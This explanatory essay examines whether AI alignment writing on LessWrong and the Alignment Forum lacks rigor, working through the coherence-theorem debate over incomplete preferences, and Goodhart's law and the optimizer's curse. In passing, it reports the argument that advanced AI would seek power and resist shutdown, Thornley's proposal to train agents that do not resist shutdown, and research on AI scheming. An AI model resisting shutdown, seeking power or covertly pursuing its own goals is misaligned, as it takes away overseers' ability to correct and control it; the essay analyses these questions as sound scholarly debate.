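# The rigor objection to alignment writing on forums: prior work, overstated claims and sympathetic readers

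## What the objection says and what would test it

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. Much of its conceptual work first appeared on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people can publish without a literature review or referees. Critics say this work lacks rigor and that forum authors rediscover ideas from statistics, economics and machine learning, claim more than they have shown, and write for readers who already agree with them. Defenders reply that formal publication is too slow for the subject and that the forums offer quick, detailed criticism.

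### How the forums work

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, LessWrong was founded in March 2009, when Yudkowsky moved his essays there as seed content. These essays are known as the Sequences. Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to LessWrong's FAQ, he set up the new site as the institute's property, and his writing attracted many people who cared about both reasoning and AI. The institute therefore already had an audience for its arguments about dangerous AI without having gained it through journals.

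Specialists got their own site, the Agent Foundations Forum, around 2015. The Alignment Forum replaced it, with a test version in July 2018 and a full launch on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum. The LessWrong team runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum from one database, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. In the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the team grants that journals or conferences might once have been the best format, but it now sees more promise in a forum with immediate publication, easy linking and "distributed rating of quality", by which it means peer review.

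Anyone can open a LessWrong account. Moderators read a new user's first post and first comment before either goes live and check the next few. After that, the user can publish without prior review. In the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, the moderators also ask newcomers to address existing arguments on their topic, by which they mean arguments in earlier LessWrong threads and the Sequences. This resembles asking for a related-work section, the part of a paper that sets out earlier work and how the new work differs, but it covers only LessWrong's own writing, so a newcomer could satisfy it without having read any statistics.

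The Alignment Forum is narrower, with between 50 and 100 members in 2021, who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the site. Everyone else submits posts to a queue and gets a decision within three days, while the post is live on LessWrong. Rejections come with at least one sentence of explanation. To become a member, a person needs several existing members to be excited by their work; working on alignment for a living is not enough. In a thread titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a moderator compared members to curators rather than authors. A user in the same thread, whose profile appeared on a forum post, could not answer comments on it because they were not a member, which the moderator called a bug.

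Readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is karma. LessWrong ranks recent posts by a mix of karma and age. According to a table by jimrandomh and other LessWrong contributors, an ordinary vote adds one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma, while a strong vote adds between one and sixteen points. A user with 25,000 karma can add ten points to a post with one strong vote, as much as ten newcomers can add with ordinary votes. The moderators ask people to vote up what they want to see more of, so karma reflects what readers want to see at least as much as what is correct. Comments have a separate agree/disagree score, which helps, but posts did not have one when the moderators wrote their guide. Authors with enough karma (50 for posts on their personal blog, 2,000 for posts on the front page) can delete comments under their own posts and ban commenters from them.

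### What a journal or conference requires instead

In peer review, an editor or conference committee picks experts, usually two or more, to assess a manuscript before it is accepted. They can recommend acceptance, rejection or revision, and the editor can hold the paper back until the author addresses their complaints. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) uses double-blind review. Authors submit anonymously and declare their conflicts of interest, and an editor checks the paper before reviewers see it.

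The instructions to reviewers address what critics find missing on the forums. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) asks reviewers in its *Reviewer Guide* whether a paper differs enough from prior published work. AAAI, a large AI conference, asks its 2026 reviewers to check whether authors have put their contribution in its proper context. The most important test in TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* is whether convincing evidence supports the claims, and authors whose evidence falls short may either run more experiments or reduce the claims. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, asks its reviewers a similar question about support.

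Reviewers may not follow their instructions. Sympathetic readers turn up in peer review too, and NeurIPS has an anti-collusion rule because a few reviewers had bid deceptively for the papers they would assess. Peer review also takes time. TMLR's editors reported a median of 97 days for short papers in 2024, compared with 126 for NeurIPS and over 200 for JMLR. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told the AI news site Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. The article quoting him, *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), also describes overworked computer scientists handing their reviews to ChatGPT.

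### Three charges, and why to keep them apart

The objection combines three charges. *Rediscovery* means deriving or naming something already established in another literature without knowing or saying so. *Overstatement* means making a stronger claim than the theorem, argument or data supports. The charge of a *sympathetic audience* is that the people who vote and comment share the author's assumptions, so their approval is weak evidence.

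Each of the three charges can be true without the others. An author might prove a theorem that has been in textbooks for decades, claim exactly what the proof supports, and face hostile commenters who check every line. The only fault there is rediscovery. Another author might make an original argument that an outcome is possible, but claim that it is likely. Or a post may be new and careful, but everyone who voted for it may have already agreed with its conclusion. The post isn't at fault, but an outsider can learn very little from its karma. Readers can easily mistake an example of one charge for evidence of the others.

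Some cases of rediscovery are much more serious faults than others, as an example from elementary statistics can illustrate. If *n* measurements of one quantity have independent errors, each with variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*n*, which is 0.05σ² for twenty measurements.

If a forum author works this out from scratch and states it correctly, the rederivation is harmless. The author loses an afternoon, and some readers learn a little statistics. Repeating old material is not a fault in itself. The moderators' guide cites a 2014 comment in which Yudkowsky put the Sequences at 60% standard positions, 25% ideas that one could find elsewhere with some hard looking, and 15% original ideas. He added that the lively tone might have led people to think more of it was new. Old material becomes a problem when readers cannot tell it apart from the original ideas.

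Suppose the author calls the effect "consensus sharpening", and other people start a research program under that name. Nobody who searches for the new term will find what statisticians know about correlated errors. If *n* measurements have errors with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ (zero or more), the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, which never falls below ρσ² however many measurements one adds. The researchers will eventually run into that floor and have to discover it for themselves.

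Misuse of a known result is a different problem. Here the author cites the textbook and keeps the standard name, but applies σ²/*n* to the pooled estimates of twenty AI models whose errors are not independent, because the models learned from much the same data. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the true variance is 0.525σ², more than ten times the post's figure. A literature review would not have caught this, because the author already cites the right reference. Somebody has to check the theorem's conditions. Misuse also overlaps with overstatement, since the author claims more than the theorem supports.

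### Goertzel in 2010, Karnofsky in 2012

The early critics cared mostly about overstatement. Ben Goertzel was building an open-source system meant to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad, human-like abilities. Commenters influenced by the Singularity Institute told him that this could kill everyone. He replied on his blog with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), which defines the "Scary Idea" as the claim that advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no "clear logical argument" for this claim. He asked for a link to one and promised to revise his post if he received it.

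Goertzel then wrote out the argument himself, with four premises. The first is that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. The second is that human values are complex and fragile, so a near copy of them may not be good enough. The third is that a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI rapidly improves its own intelligence, is fairly likely past a certain point. The fourth is that a hard takeoff from anything other than a provably friendly design would very probably produce a system with no respect for human survival. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises, but he found only the first reasonably plausible and had seen no careful argument for the other three. So he was missing a defense of the premises more than a statement of the argument. He also wanted researchers to change their method by building early, limited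 AGI systems, studying them, and developing theory and experiment together.

Someone soon linked to his critique on LessWrong, and on 1 November, three days after he published it, a user there followed with a post titled "What I would like the SIAI to publish". In January 2012 the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a published debate with him, the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue*.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, went further in 2012 with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted it only on LessWrong, on the grounds that everyone interested would see it there. He called the institute's case "both wrong and poorly argued" and gave three main objections:

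- Even an AGI whose safety proof 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked would, he thought, turn out disastrously more than 90% of the time, because complex plans usually fail without feedback.
- The institute had ignored the difference between an *agent*, which acts to maximize something, and a *tool*, which works out options and displays them, as Google Maps does with routes.
- Its scenario depended on more separate assumptions than it first appeared to, among them a sudden jump to AGI.

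For the point about safety proofs, he quoted a LessWrong comment in which Wei Dai did draw on outside literature, that of cryptography, where proofs of security often turn out to be wrong or to formalize the wrong notion of security.

Karnofsky said he would read up to 50,000 words of replies if the institute officially authorized them. He wanted impressive people to endorse its specific arguments on the record, and he wanted achievements that outsiders could recognize as a test of its thinking. Unlike Goertzel, he also charged that the institute was too selective about whose feedback it took seriously and favored people who shared its preconceptions. He suspected that fans of the Sequences credited Yudkowsky with superior rationality without checking how much of the content was novel. Muehlhauser, who saw a draft, agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not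 answered "in clear argumentative writing". By September 2012 both Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had posted replies.

### The objection now

Academics still make the complaint, now mainly about rediscovery. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network. They say the newcomers don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong that some more established academics see the site's claims, such as that AIs will be rational agents, and conclude that its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where confidence most exceeds knowledge. In 2023 he listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia had given him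 for not publishing in machine learning venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which comes close to conceding the charge about sympathetic readers.

That charge applies beyond forum posts, since a preprint or even a refereed paper can also have a sympathetic audience. Transformer also quotes a group of researchers who worry about groupthink in studies of scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue their own goals. They say a small, tight-knit set of overlapping authors wrote most of those papers, and they see a parallel with the ape-language research of fifty years ago.

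This is thin evidence. Transformer gives no example of a method that the newcomers reinvented, and Krueger was describing an impression that academics form, fairly or not. Testing the objection requires choosing particular posts and asking five questions about each.

- **What did people already know, and where?** Missing a standard textbook result is worse than missing an obscure paper that uses different vocabulary. The answer also has to show that the older work would have helped.
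- **Did the post cite it?** If the author cited the result and got its conditions wrong, the fault is misuse, and more reading would not have prevented it.
- **Who found the fault, and how long after publication?** A commenter who finds it within a week has done a referee's job in far less than 97 days. If it took years, the early readers missed it or kept quiet. Only faults that somebody found leave a record, so documented cases cannot give the rate at which forums miss them.
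- **Did the critic come from outside?** This is a matter of degree. Goertzel was an adviser to the institute he criticized and had once held the title of its director of research. Krueger posts on LessWrong. Transformer's main funder is also one of the largest funders of AI safety work.
- **What did the author change?** An author may correct the text, narrow the claim, argue back or do nothing. A journal editor can make acceptance depend on the correction. On a forum the original can stay up as first written, with the karma it earned before anyone noticed the mistake.

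## Decision theory: the claim that theorems force agents to maximise expected utility

One of the oldest arguments in alignment writing, held by many writers, is that theorems from economics and statistics more or less force a sufficiently advanced AI to *maximize expected utility*. An agent does this if it gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. If an option leads to outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its expected utility is *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …. Anyone can look up the theorems, so this is a good first case for the charge of overstatement.

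### The argument and the four axioms

One strategy *dominates* another if it leaves the agent better off in some respect the agent cares about and worse off in none. A *money pump* is a series of trades that leads an agent into a dominated strategy. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap it prefers. Starting with an apple, it pays for a cherry, then for a banana, then for an apple. It now has an apple again, but three cents less than it started with.

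From examples like this the argument goes in three steps:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So one can represent sufficiently advanced AI as maximizing expected utility.

Writers usually add that such an AI would probably seek power and resources and resist shutdown. They call the results behind the first step *coherence theorems*. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky described a large family of these theorems that all point to expected utility. He granted that expected utility has "a scattering of academic competitors, because academia is academia", but thought none had comparable support.

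The best-known result in the family is the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are gambles with known probabilities (a sure thing counts as one). One can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
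- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

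### What the theorems prove

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that the first step of the argument is false. He went through the theorems that people cite and checked what each one proves. He wrote the post during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, and he thanked another user for helping him get it onto the members-only Alignment Forum.

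The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences satisfying four axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. It does not mention trades, losses or dominated strategies, and it does not apply to agents that violate an axiom. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem, which differs mainly in deriving the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given.

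Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, so they spend $1.20 to get $1 back. But they lose money because their probabilities add up to more than 100%. Dutch book arguments don't constrain preferences, which are what the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are about.

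The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that agents must maximise expected utility. It concerns agents that choose their actions after making observations. Such an agent's policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible state of the world a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent without complete preferences will do anything wasteful.

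Thornley traces the mistake to Steve Omohundro's 2007 paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. On Thornley's reading, he overlooked completeness and so mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity. The fruit trader can exploit only cycles, and an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no view on how A compares with C has intransitive preferences without a cycle.

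Omohundro also overlooked continuity. He described his argument about gambles as a simpler variant of one that Green had published in 1987, but Green had assumed every axiom except independence and claimed to give only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence. So Omohundro's mistake was more misuse of a known result than ignorance of it. Readers had to open Green's paper to see that it assumed most of what Omohundro wanted to derive.

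### A money pump for incomplete preferences

If the theorems don't establish completeness, perhaps a money pump can. An agent that has to choose will choose something, but it may still lack a preference between the options, in one of two ways. Someone who is *indifferent* between two pots of $10 will take either, and adding a dollar to one pot makes them prefer it. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may also prefer neither, but adding a dollar to the egg may still leave them without a preference. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules such gaps out.

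The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discussed it in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. Here A is the egg, A-minus is the same egg minus a dollar, and B is the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but it has gaps between A and B and between A-minus and B.

1. The agent has A, and a trader offers B for it. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
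2. The agent now has B, and the trader offers A-minus for it. The agent doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so it may accept again.
3. The agent ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A, and it knew from the start which trades were coming.

An indifferent agent would be safe. It would consider A and B equally good, so it would prefer B to A-minus and refuse the second trade.

The weak point is that the agent only "may" make the trades, since none of its preferences compels it to make either. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent never pick something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. By the second trade, the agent has turned down A, which it prefers to A-minus, so it refuses and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

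He also proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent gave up A to reach a choice between B and C, and B is worse than A. The policy rules out B and leaves only C. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C. Both options would be worse than A, so an agent that could foresee the choice would have kept A.

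Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences compel it at every step. It relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has already passed up. Thornley's policy violates this principle. But Gustafsson was arguing about what rationality requires, whereas a forecast about AI needs the premise that advanced systems *will in fact* ignore the options they have passed up. Thornley sees little reason to believe this, since paying attention to those options protects the agent. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences either.

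Thornley's own argument needed correcting after a commenter imagined an agent that turns down gamble X for a better gamble Y, and then Y comes out badly. A slightly worse version of X would now be an improvement, but the policy forbids the agent to take it. Thornley agreed, and said the policy should apply only if the agent has learned nothing relevant since turning down X. He made this correction in the comments, but the post still has the original wording. In another exchange, he said he had become less sure that one should assume an AI knows its future trades in advance. He conceded that without that assumption, a money pump might give some reason to expect transitive preferences.

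### Earlier critics

Thornley wrote that the error "seems to have gone uncorrected for more than a decade". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on the EA Forum copy and pointed to his own 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

A forum reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces his case to two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function that ranks twitching above everything else. So a system that can be represented as a utility maximizer isn't necessarily pursuing a goal. This is a good objection to what people do with the argument's conclusion, but it doesn't challenge the argument's first step. Shah repeats that step in his post, writing that anyone who deviates from the theory "must be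 executing a dominated strategy". Thornley lists the post among the works that contain the error.

Shah had a better claim to priority for another point in the post, that no coherence argument shows an agent must have preferences to begin with. He told Thornley that this was the same as the point about completeness, and that he had left the axiom out because plain English was enough. Thornley agreed that the points were good. Still, a reader of the 2018 post would not have learned which assumption was missing from which theorem, and Shah may not have known himself. He was one of the forum's most careful critics of the argument, yet he had earlier told John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, that he did not know the formal statements of the coherence theorems other than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. He added that he was about 98% confident that none of them would change his objection,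 and he was probably right about that. Wentworth answered that it was wildly misleading to describe all behavior as maximizing expected utility, because this works only on a trivial notion of outcomes, such as whole histories of the universe. He said that with ordinary limited resources, the theorems are informative even about a bacterium looking for food. Shah granted that the phrase was misleading in isolation, and said his target was the abstract argument, which leaves such details out.

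Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) opens with the usual claim that a system either maximizes a utility function or throws away resources, then gives a counterexample in the next paragraph. An agent that has pepperoni pizza won't trade it for mushroom, and an agent that has mushroom won't trade it for pepperoni. Nobody can exploit this agent, and no utility function over toppings describes it. Wentworth models it as a committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree to any trade. He adds that financial markets, the standard example of something nobody can exploit, generally have no single utility function either.

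The counterexample was on LessWrong more than three years before Thornley's post, but Wentworth presented it as a generalization of the coherence theorems and did not tell people to stop citing them. Thornley also points out a flaw in Wentworth's agent. If it is offered a swap from A to B, followed by a swap from B to something better than A, it refuses the first swap and misses the gain.

Thornley's "more than a decade" is accurate whichever post we count to, since Shah's came eleven years after Omohundro's paper, Wentworth's twelve and Thornley's own sixteen. Thornley's remark that nobody seemed to have challenged the first step is less fair to Wentworth, who had refuted that step without saying so.

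Outside the forums, economists and statisticians had been working without the completeness axiom for decades. Robert Aumann published a utility theory that drops it in 1962. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences*, published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2006, a year before Omohundro's paper, shows that deleting completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty leaves a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. Wentworth ended his 2019 post by conjecturing that, under uncertainty, a committee of expected utility maximizers could represent any system that nobody can exploit, and he called this "a wide-open problem". Nau's theorem is very close to this conjecture, and Wentworth did not cite it, but it doesn't settle the problem, because Nau started from axioms and did not deal with preferences that depend on the agent's past. Wentworth also coined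 the term "weak utility" for a utility function that leaves some pairs of options undecided, and said he knew of no standard name.

A smaller rediscovery also occurred in the comments on Thornley's post, where a commenter conjectured that an agent with gaps in its preferences behaves as though it had picked a utility function at random and then kept to it. Thornley replied with a theorem from an existing paper that roughly matched the conjecture. The rediscovery did no harm here because Thornley knew the literature.

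### The replies to Thornley

Many commenters objected to the title. One compared it to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because Kenneth Arrow's theorem has assumptions. Others preferred a looser definition taken from Yudkowsky, in which a coherence theorem is any result showing that an agent that avoids some self-defeating behavior X must be consistent in some way Y. Shah gave a small theorem of this kind. If an agent can name a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences contain no cycles.

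Thornley answered that people could use the term however they liked, but that whatever they put in for X and Y, either no such theorem exists or the theorem is too weak to deliver the argument's conclusion. Shah's theorem is too weak, since an agent without cycles in its preferences may still have gaps in them. They eventually agreed, correctly, that if an agent has *complete* preferences and does not pursue dominated strategies, it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. They still disagreed about how much it mattered to leave out the word "complete". Shah thought that nobody should expect an English summary of a theorem to list every condition. That's reasonable for conditions no one would dispute, but economists had been disputing completeness since at least 1962. Thornley's title still invites misreading, and Thornley could have avoided much of the quarrel by including the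 word "complete" in it.

Yudkowsky replied with what he presented as the missing proof. For transitivity, he used the penny-a-trade cycle. For completeness, he would swap any two goods the agent couldn't compare in whichever direction helped him complete a money pump, assuming that an agent with no preference wouldn't object. He wrote that with the complete class theorem added, at least one coherence theorem exists. Thornley repeated from his post that the cycle doesn't establish transitivity and that an agent following his policy *would* object to the second swap.

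Yudkowsky then said that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock either, because a rock has no preferences, and asked how Thornley's example was different. Thornley said a rock can be treated as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. Yudkowsky kept asking for a concrete agent, with inputs and actions, that was "incoherent yet not dominated". Thornley described one with a gap between A and B, and predicted that it would not satisfy Yudkowsky. Other commenters asked Yudkowsky how the agent in the post was dominated, and he did not answer them in the thread. Yudkowsky's request for a concrete agent was fair, since Thornley's examples are schematic, but the burden of proof lay with the people who said that a theorem existed.

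A subtler objection came from commenters who regard decision theory as a theory of outward behavior only. They argued that an agent that remembers what it has turned down will look more and more like one with complete preferences from the outside. Thornley answered that behavior alone never shows whether an agent is wasting anything. An agent that pays to go from vanilla to strawberry to chocolate and back to vanilla is losing money if it cares about flavors, but not if it enjoys the sequence of trades. The argument yields no predictions until someone specifies what the preferences are about, and then an observer can also detect gaps in them.

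In June 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued against committees in *Why Not Subagents?*, four years after Wentworth had made the case for them. They held that gaps in an agent's preferences do lead it into dominated strategies, because the committee's members would do better by making deals with one another. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two trades is offered. One would give the first member 3 units of utility and take 1 from the second, and the other would do the reverse. If every trade needs unanimous consent, the member who would lose vetoes whichever one is offered. If the members agree beforehand to accept either, each can expect to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1. By making enough deals of this kind, the committee would come to behave like an agent with complete preferences.

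Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written that summer, is a formal answer. Petersen has the agent compare whole plans instead of single trades. The agent first rules out plans that are unacceptable at the moment of choice, then picks any remaining plan that was not dominated at an earlier point by another remaining plan. He proves that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backward from the end of the decision tree never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proof covers the missed gain that Wentworth's 2019 agent was prone to. The rule would also let an agent accept the bargain in the coin-toss example, because accepting both trades is the better plan from the start.

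A remaining worry is that such an agent gradually fills in its gaps. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have set off the other way. He proves that when an agent meets choices it had never considered, the number of options it cannot compare limits how far it fills in its gaps. Petersen thanked Thornley and Wentworth for comments on earlier drafts, so he had a hostile reader before publication.

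Only a weaker claim about tendencies survives from the original argument. Grace (2021) had already defended a version of it against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says the arguments don't imply that advanced AI must be coherent, but suggest some pressure towards coherence if the AI is at least slightly goal-directed to begin with. Some of Thornley's commenters added that expected utility maximizers may be the most natural kind of powerful agent to build. Neither claim is a theorem, though either could be true.

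### Papers, posts and journals

Thornley's appendix quotes fourteen works that contain the error. Only two are papers, both by Omohundro, and the rest are forum posts, a comment, web pages, dialogues and a talk. Two of the web pages carry notices that nobody has fully reviewed them. The examples show that the mistake began in a paper and that forum authors repeated it for years, but Thornley calls the list a selection, so it can't show how common the error is in each format. Votes would not have helped an outsider spot the error, since Yudkowsky's post and Thornley's attack on it both have 158 karma on LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page.

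A later safety proposal relies on dropping the neglected axiom, completeness. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) suggests training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they won't resist shutdown. If an agent's preferences are complete, a small advantage to staying on can make it resist shutdown, and a small advantage to being off can make it seek shutdown. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between the two options even when one of them becomes slightly better. If the theorems had proved what people said they proved, no capable agent of this kind could avoid wasting resources.

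Philosophers were examining the argument at the same time. When Thornley asked Adam Bales for comments on his post, Bales sent back his own draft paper on coherence arguments, which took a somewhat different view of money pumps. Gustafsson, whose book contains the most careful case for completeness, has since studied agents that lack it. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) examines a rule that compares gambles by their chances of yielding an outcome at least as good as a given one. The rule is simple when an agent can rank all outcomes from worst to best, but an agent with incomplete preferences has no single ranking of this kind.

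## Statistics and economics: Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse

The coherence argument was mainly a case of overstatement, but Goodhart's law is a better candidate for rediscovery because several fields studied it long before LessWrong existed. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a company pays programmers per line of code, they write more lines, and the line count becomes a worse guide to how much useful work they did. The law matters for alignment because people train AI systems to score well on some measure of what they want, and a more capable system searches harder for high scores.

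*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the psychologist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem described by Goodhart's law first, and says Goodhart noticed it independently.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, posted a "Goodhart Taxonomy" on LessWrong. He wrote V for the true goal and U for the proxy, the measure that someone optimizes in its place. He then described four ways in which pushing up U can fail to deliver V. The basketball examples are partly his and partly his commenters':

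- **Regressional.** The proxy is the goal plus noise, so picking a high U also picks lucky noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer probably plays worse than a star who is 6'3".
- **Causal.** U and V are correlated, but raising U does nothing for V. High-heeled shoes make a team taller and no better.
- **Extremal.** The correlation holds in ordinary cases and breaks in extreme ones. The tallest man on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
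- **Adversarial.** Other people know the proxy and have a reason to game it. Players who hope to turn professional lie about their height.

All four types of Goodhart's law have precedents in earlier work. Regressional Goodhart is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the 1880s after finding that the children of very tall parents tend to be tall, but less so than their parents. The causal type is the familiar warning that correlation is not causation. The extremal type resembles extrapolating beyond one's data, and a commenter objected that it therefore wasn't Goodhart's law. Garrabrant answered that it counts when optimization pushed the proxy out of its usual range. In his mathematical example, the proxy U and the goal V are correlated but confined to a disc. Choosing a higher U at first brings a higher V, but U is highest at a point on the disc's edge where V is zero.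 Economists who study incentives had already covered much of the adversarial type.

### Choosing the best of a hundred

The regressional type most closely resembles the *optimizer's curse*, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. Their simplest example, which appears on the EA Forum's topic page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Someone estimates each one with an error whose standard deviation is 1 and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The *winner's curse* in auctions works the same way, because whoever bids most for an oil field has probably overestimated the oil.

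Now suppose the options differ in value. The true value V and the error X are independent, both follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is U = V + X. For an option with score *u*,

E[V | U = *u*] = *u* · Cov(U, V) / Var(U) = *u*/2,

because the covariance is 1 and the variance of U is 2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. U has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 100 options has an average score of about 3.55 and an average true value of about 1.77. Anyone who takes the score at face value expects twice what they will get.

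They have still made the right choice. A random option is worth zero on average, and even someone who could see V directly would average only 2.51. Searching 10,000 options instead of 100 raises the score to about 5.45 and the true value to about 2.72. The disappointment grows, but the true value also rises, so the slogan that optimizing a proxy defeats its purpose is false in this model. Garrabrant called the regressional type by far the most benign of the four.

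The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. Yudkowsky gives an example in his reference article *Goodhart's Curse*. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The best-looking good action will seem worth about $12 and the best-looking bad one about $96. The chance that a bad action has the highest estimate is roughly 90%.

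Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy starts with a prior, an expectation of how good such options usually are, and pulls each estimate toward it, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. With a prior centered on zero and a standard deviation of $20, the $96 estimate shrinks to 96 × 20²/(20² + 100²), or about $3.70. The $12 estimate hardly changes, so the good action now has the higher estimate.

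Yudkowsky's own contribution was to argue that this remedy works only if the prior and the estimated variances are right, and that a system searching an enormous space of options would tend to find the places where they are wrong. He argued that it would also tend to find any errors in how people define human values for an AI. The argument is plausible but unproven, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions convincingly. He also credited a user called "111" with observing that in the normal case, picking the option with the highest proxy value is still the best strategy.

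### What the forum authors cited

The forum writers knew the older statistical work and mentioned it. A 2011 LessWrong post, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, lists Smith and Winkler's paper in its references, along with a 1984 paper by Harrison and March on the same kind of disappointment. Yudkowsky attributed the winner's curse to auction theory and the optimizer's curse to decision analysis, though he mentioned the "proposers" of the optimizer's curse without naming them. He introduced "Goodhart's Curse" as a new term for a combination of two existing ideas.

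In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier version of the taxonomy, Garrabrant listed regression to the mean, the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and overfitting as related concepts. In the taxonomy, he gave all of these except overfitting as examples of the regressional type and linked to Smith and Winkler's paper. When the link broke, a reader supplied a working one.

So Garrabrant was translating existing ideas, with links to the sources. The new part was the classification, which separates a type of failure where results only fall short of expectations from others that can make further optimization harmful. Manheim, who had already written at length about why measurement is hard, found it useful enough to comment that he should get in touch with Garrabrant about formalizing it, and they later wrote a paper together. Manheim also thought the adversarial type was the only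 one Goodhart might have had in mind.

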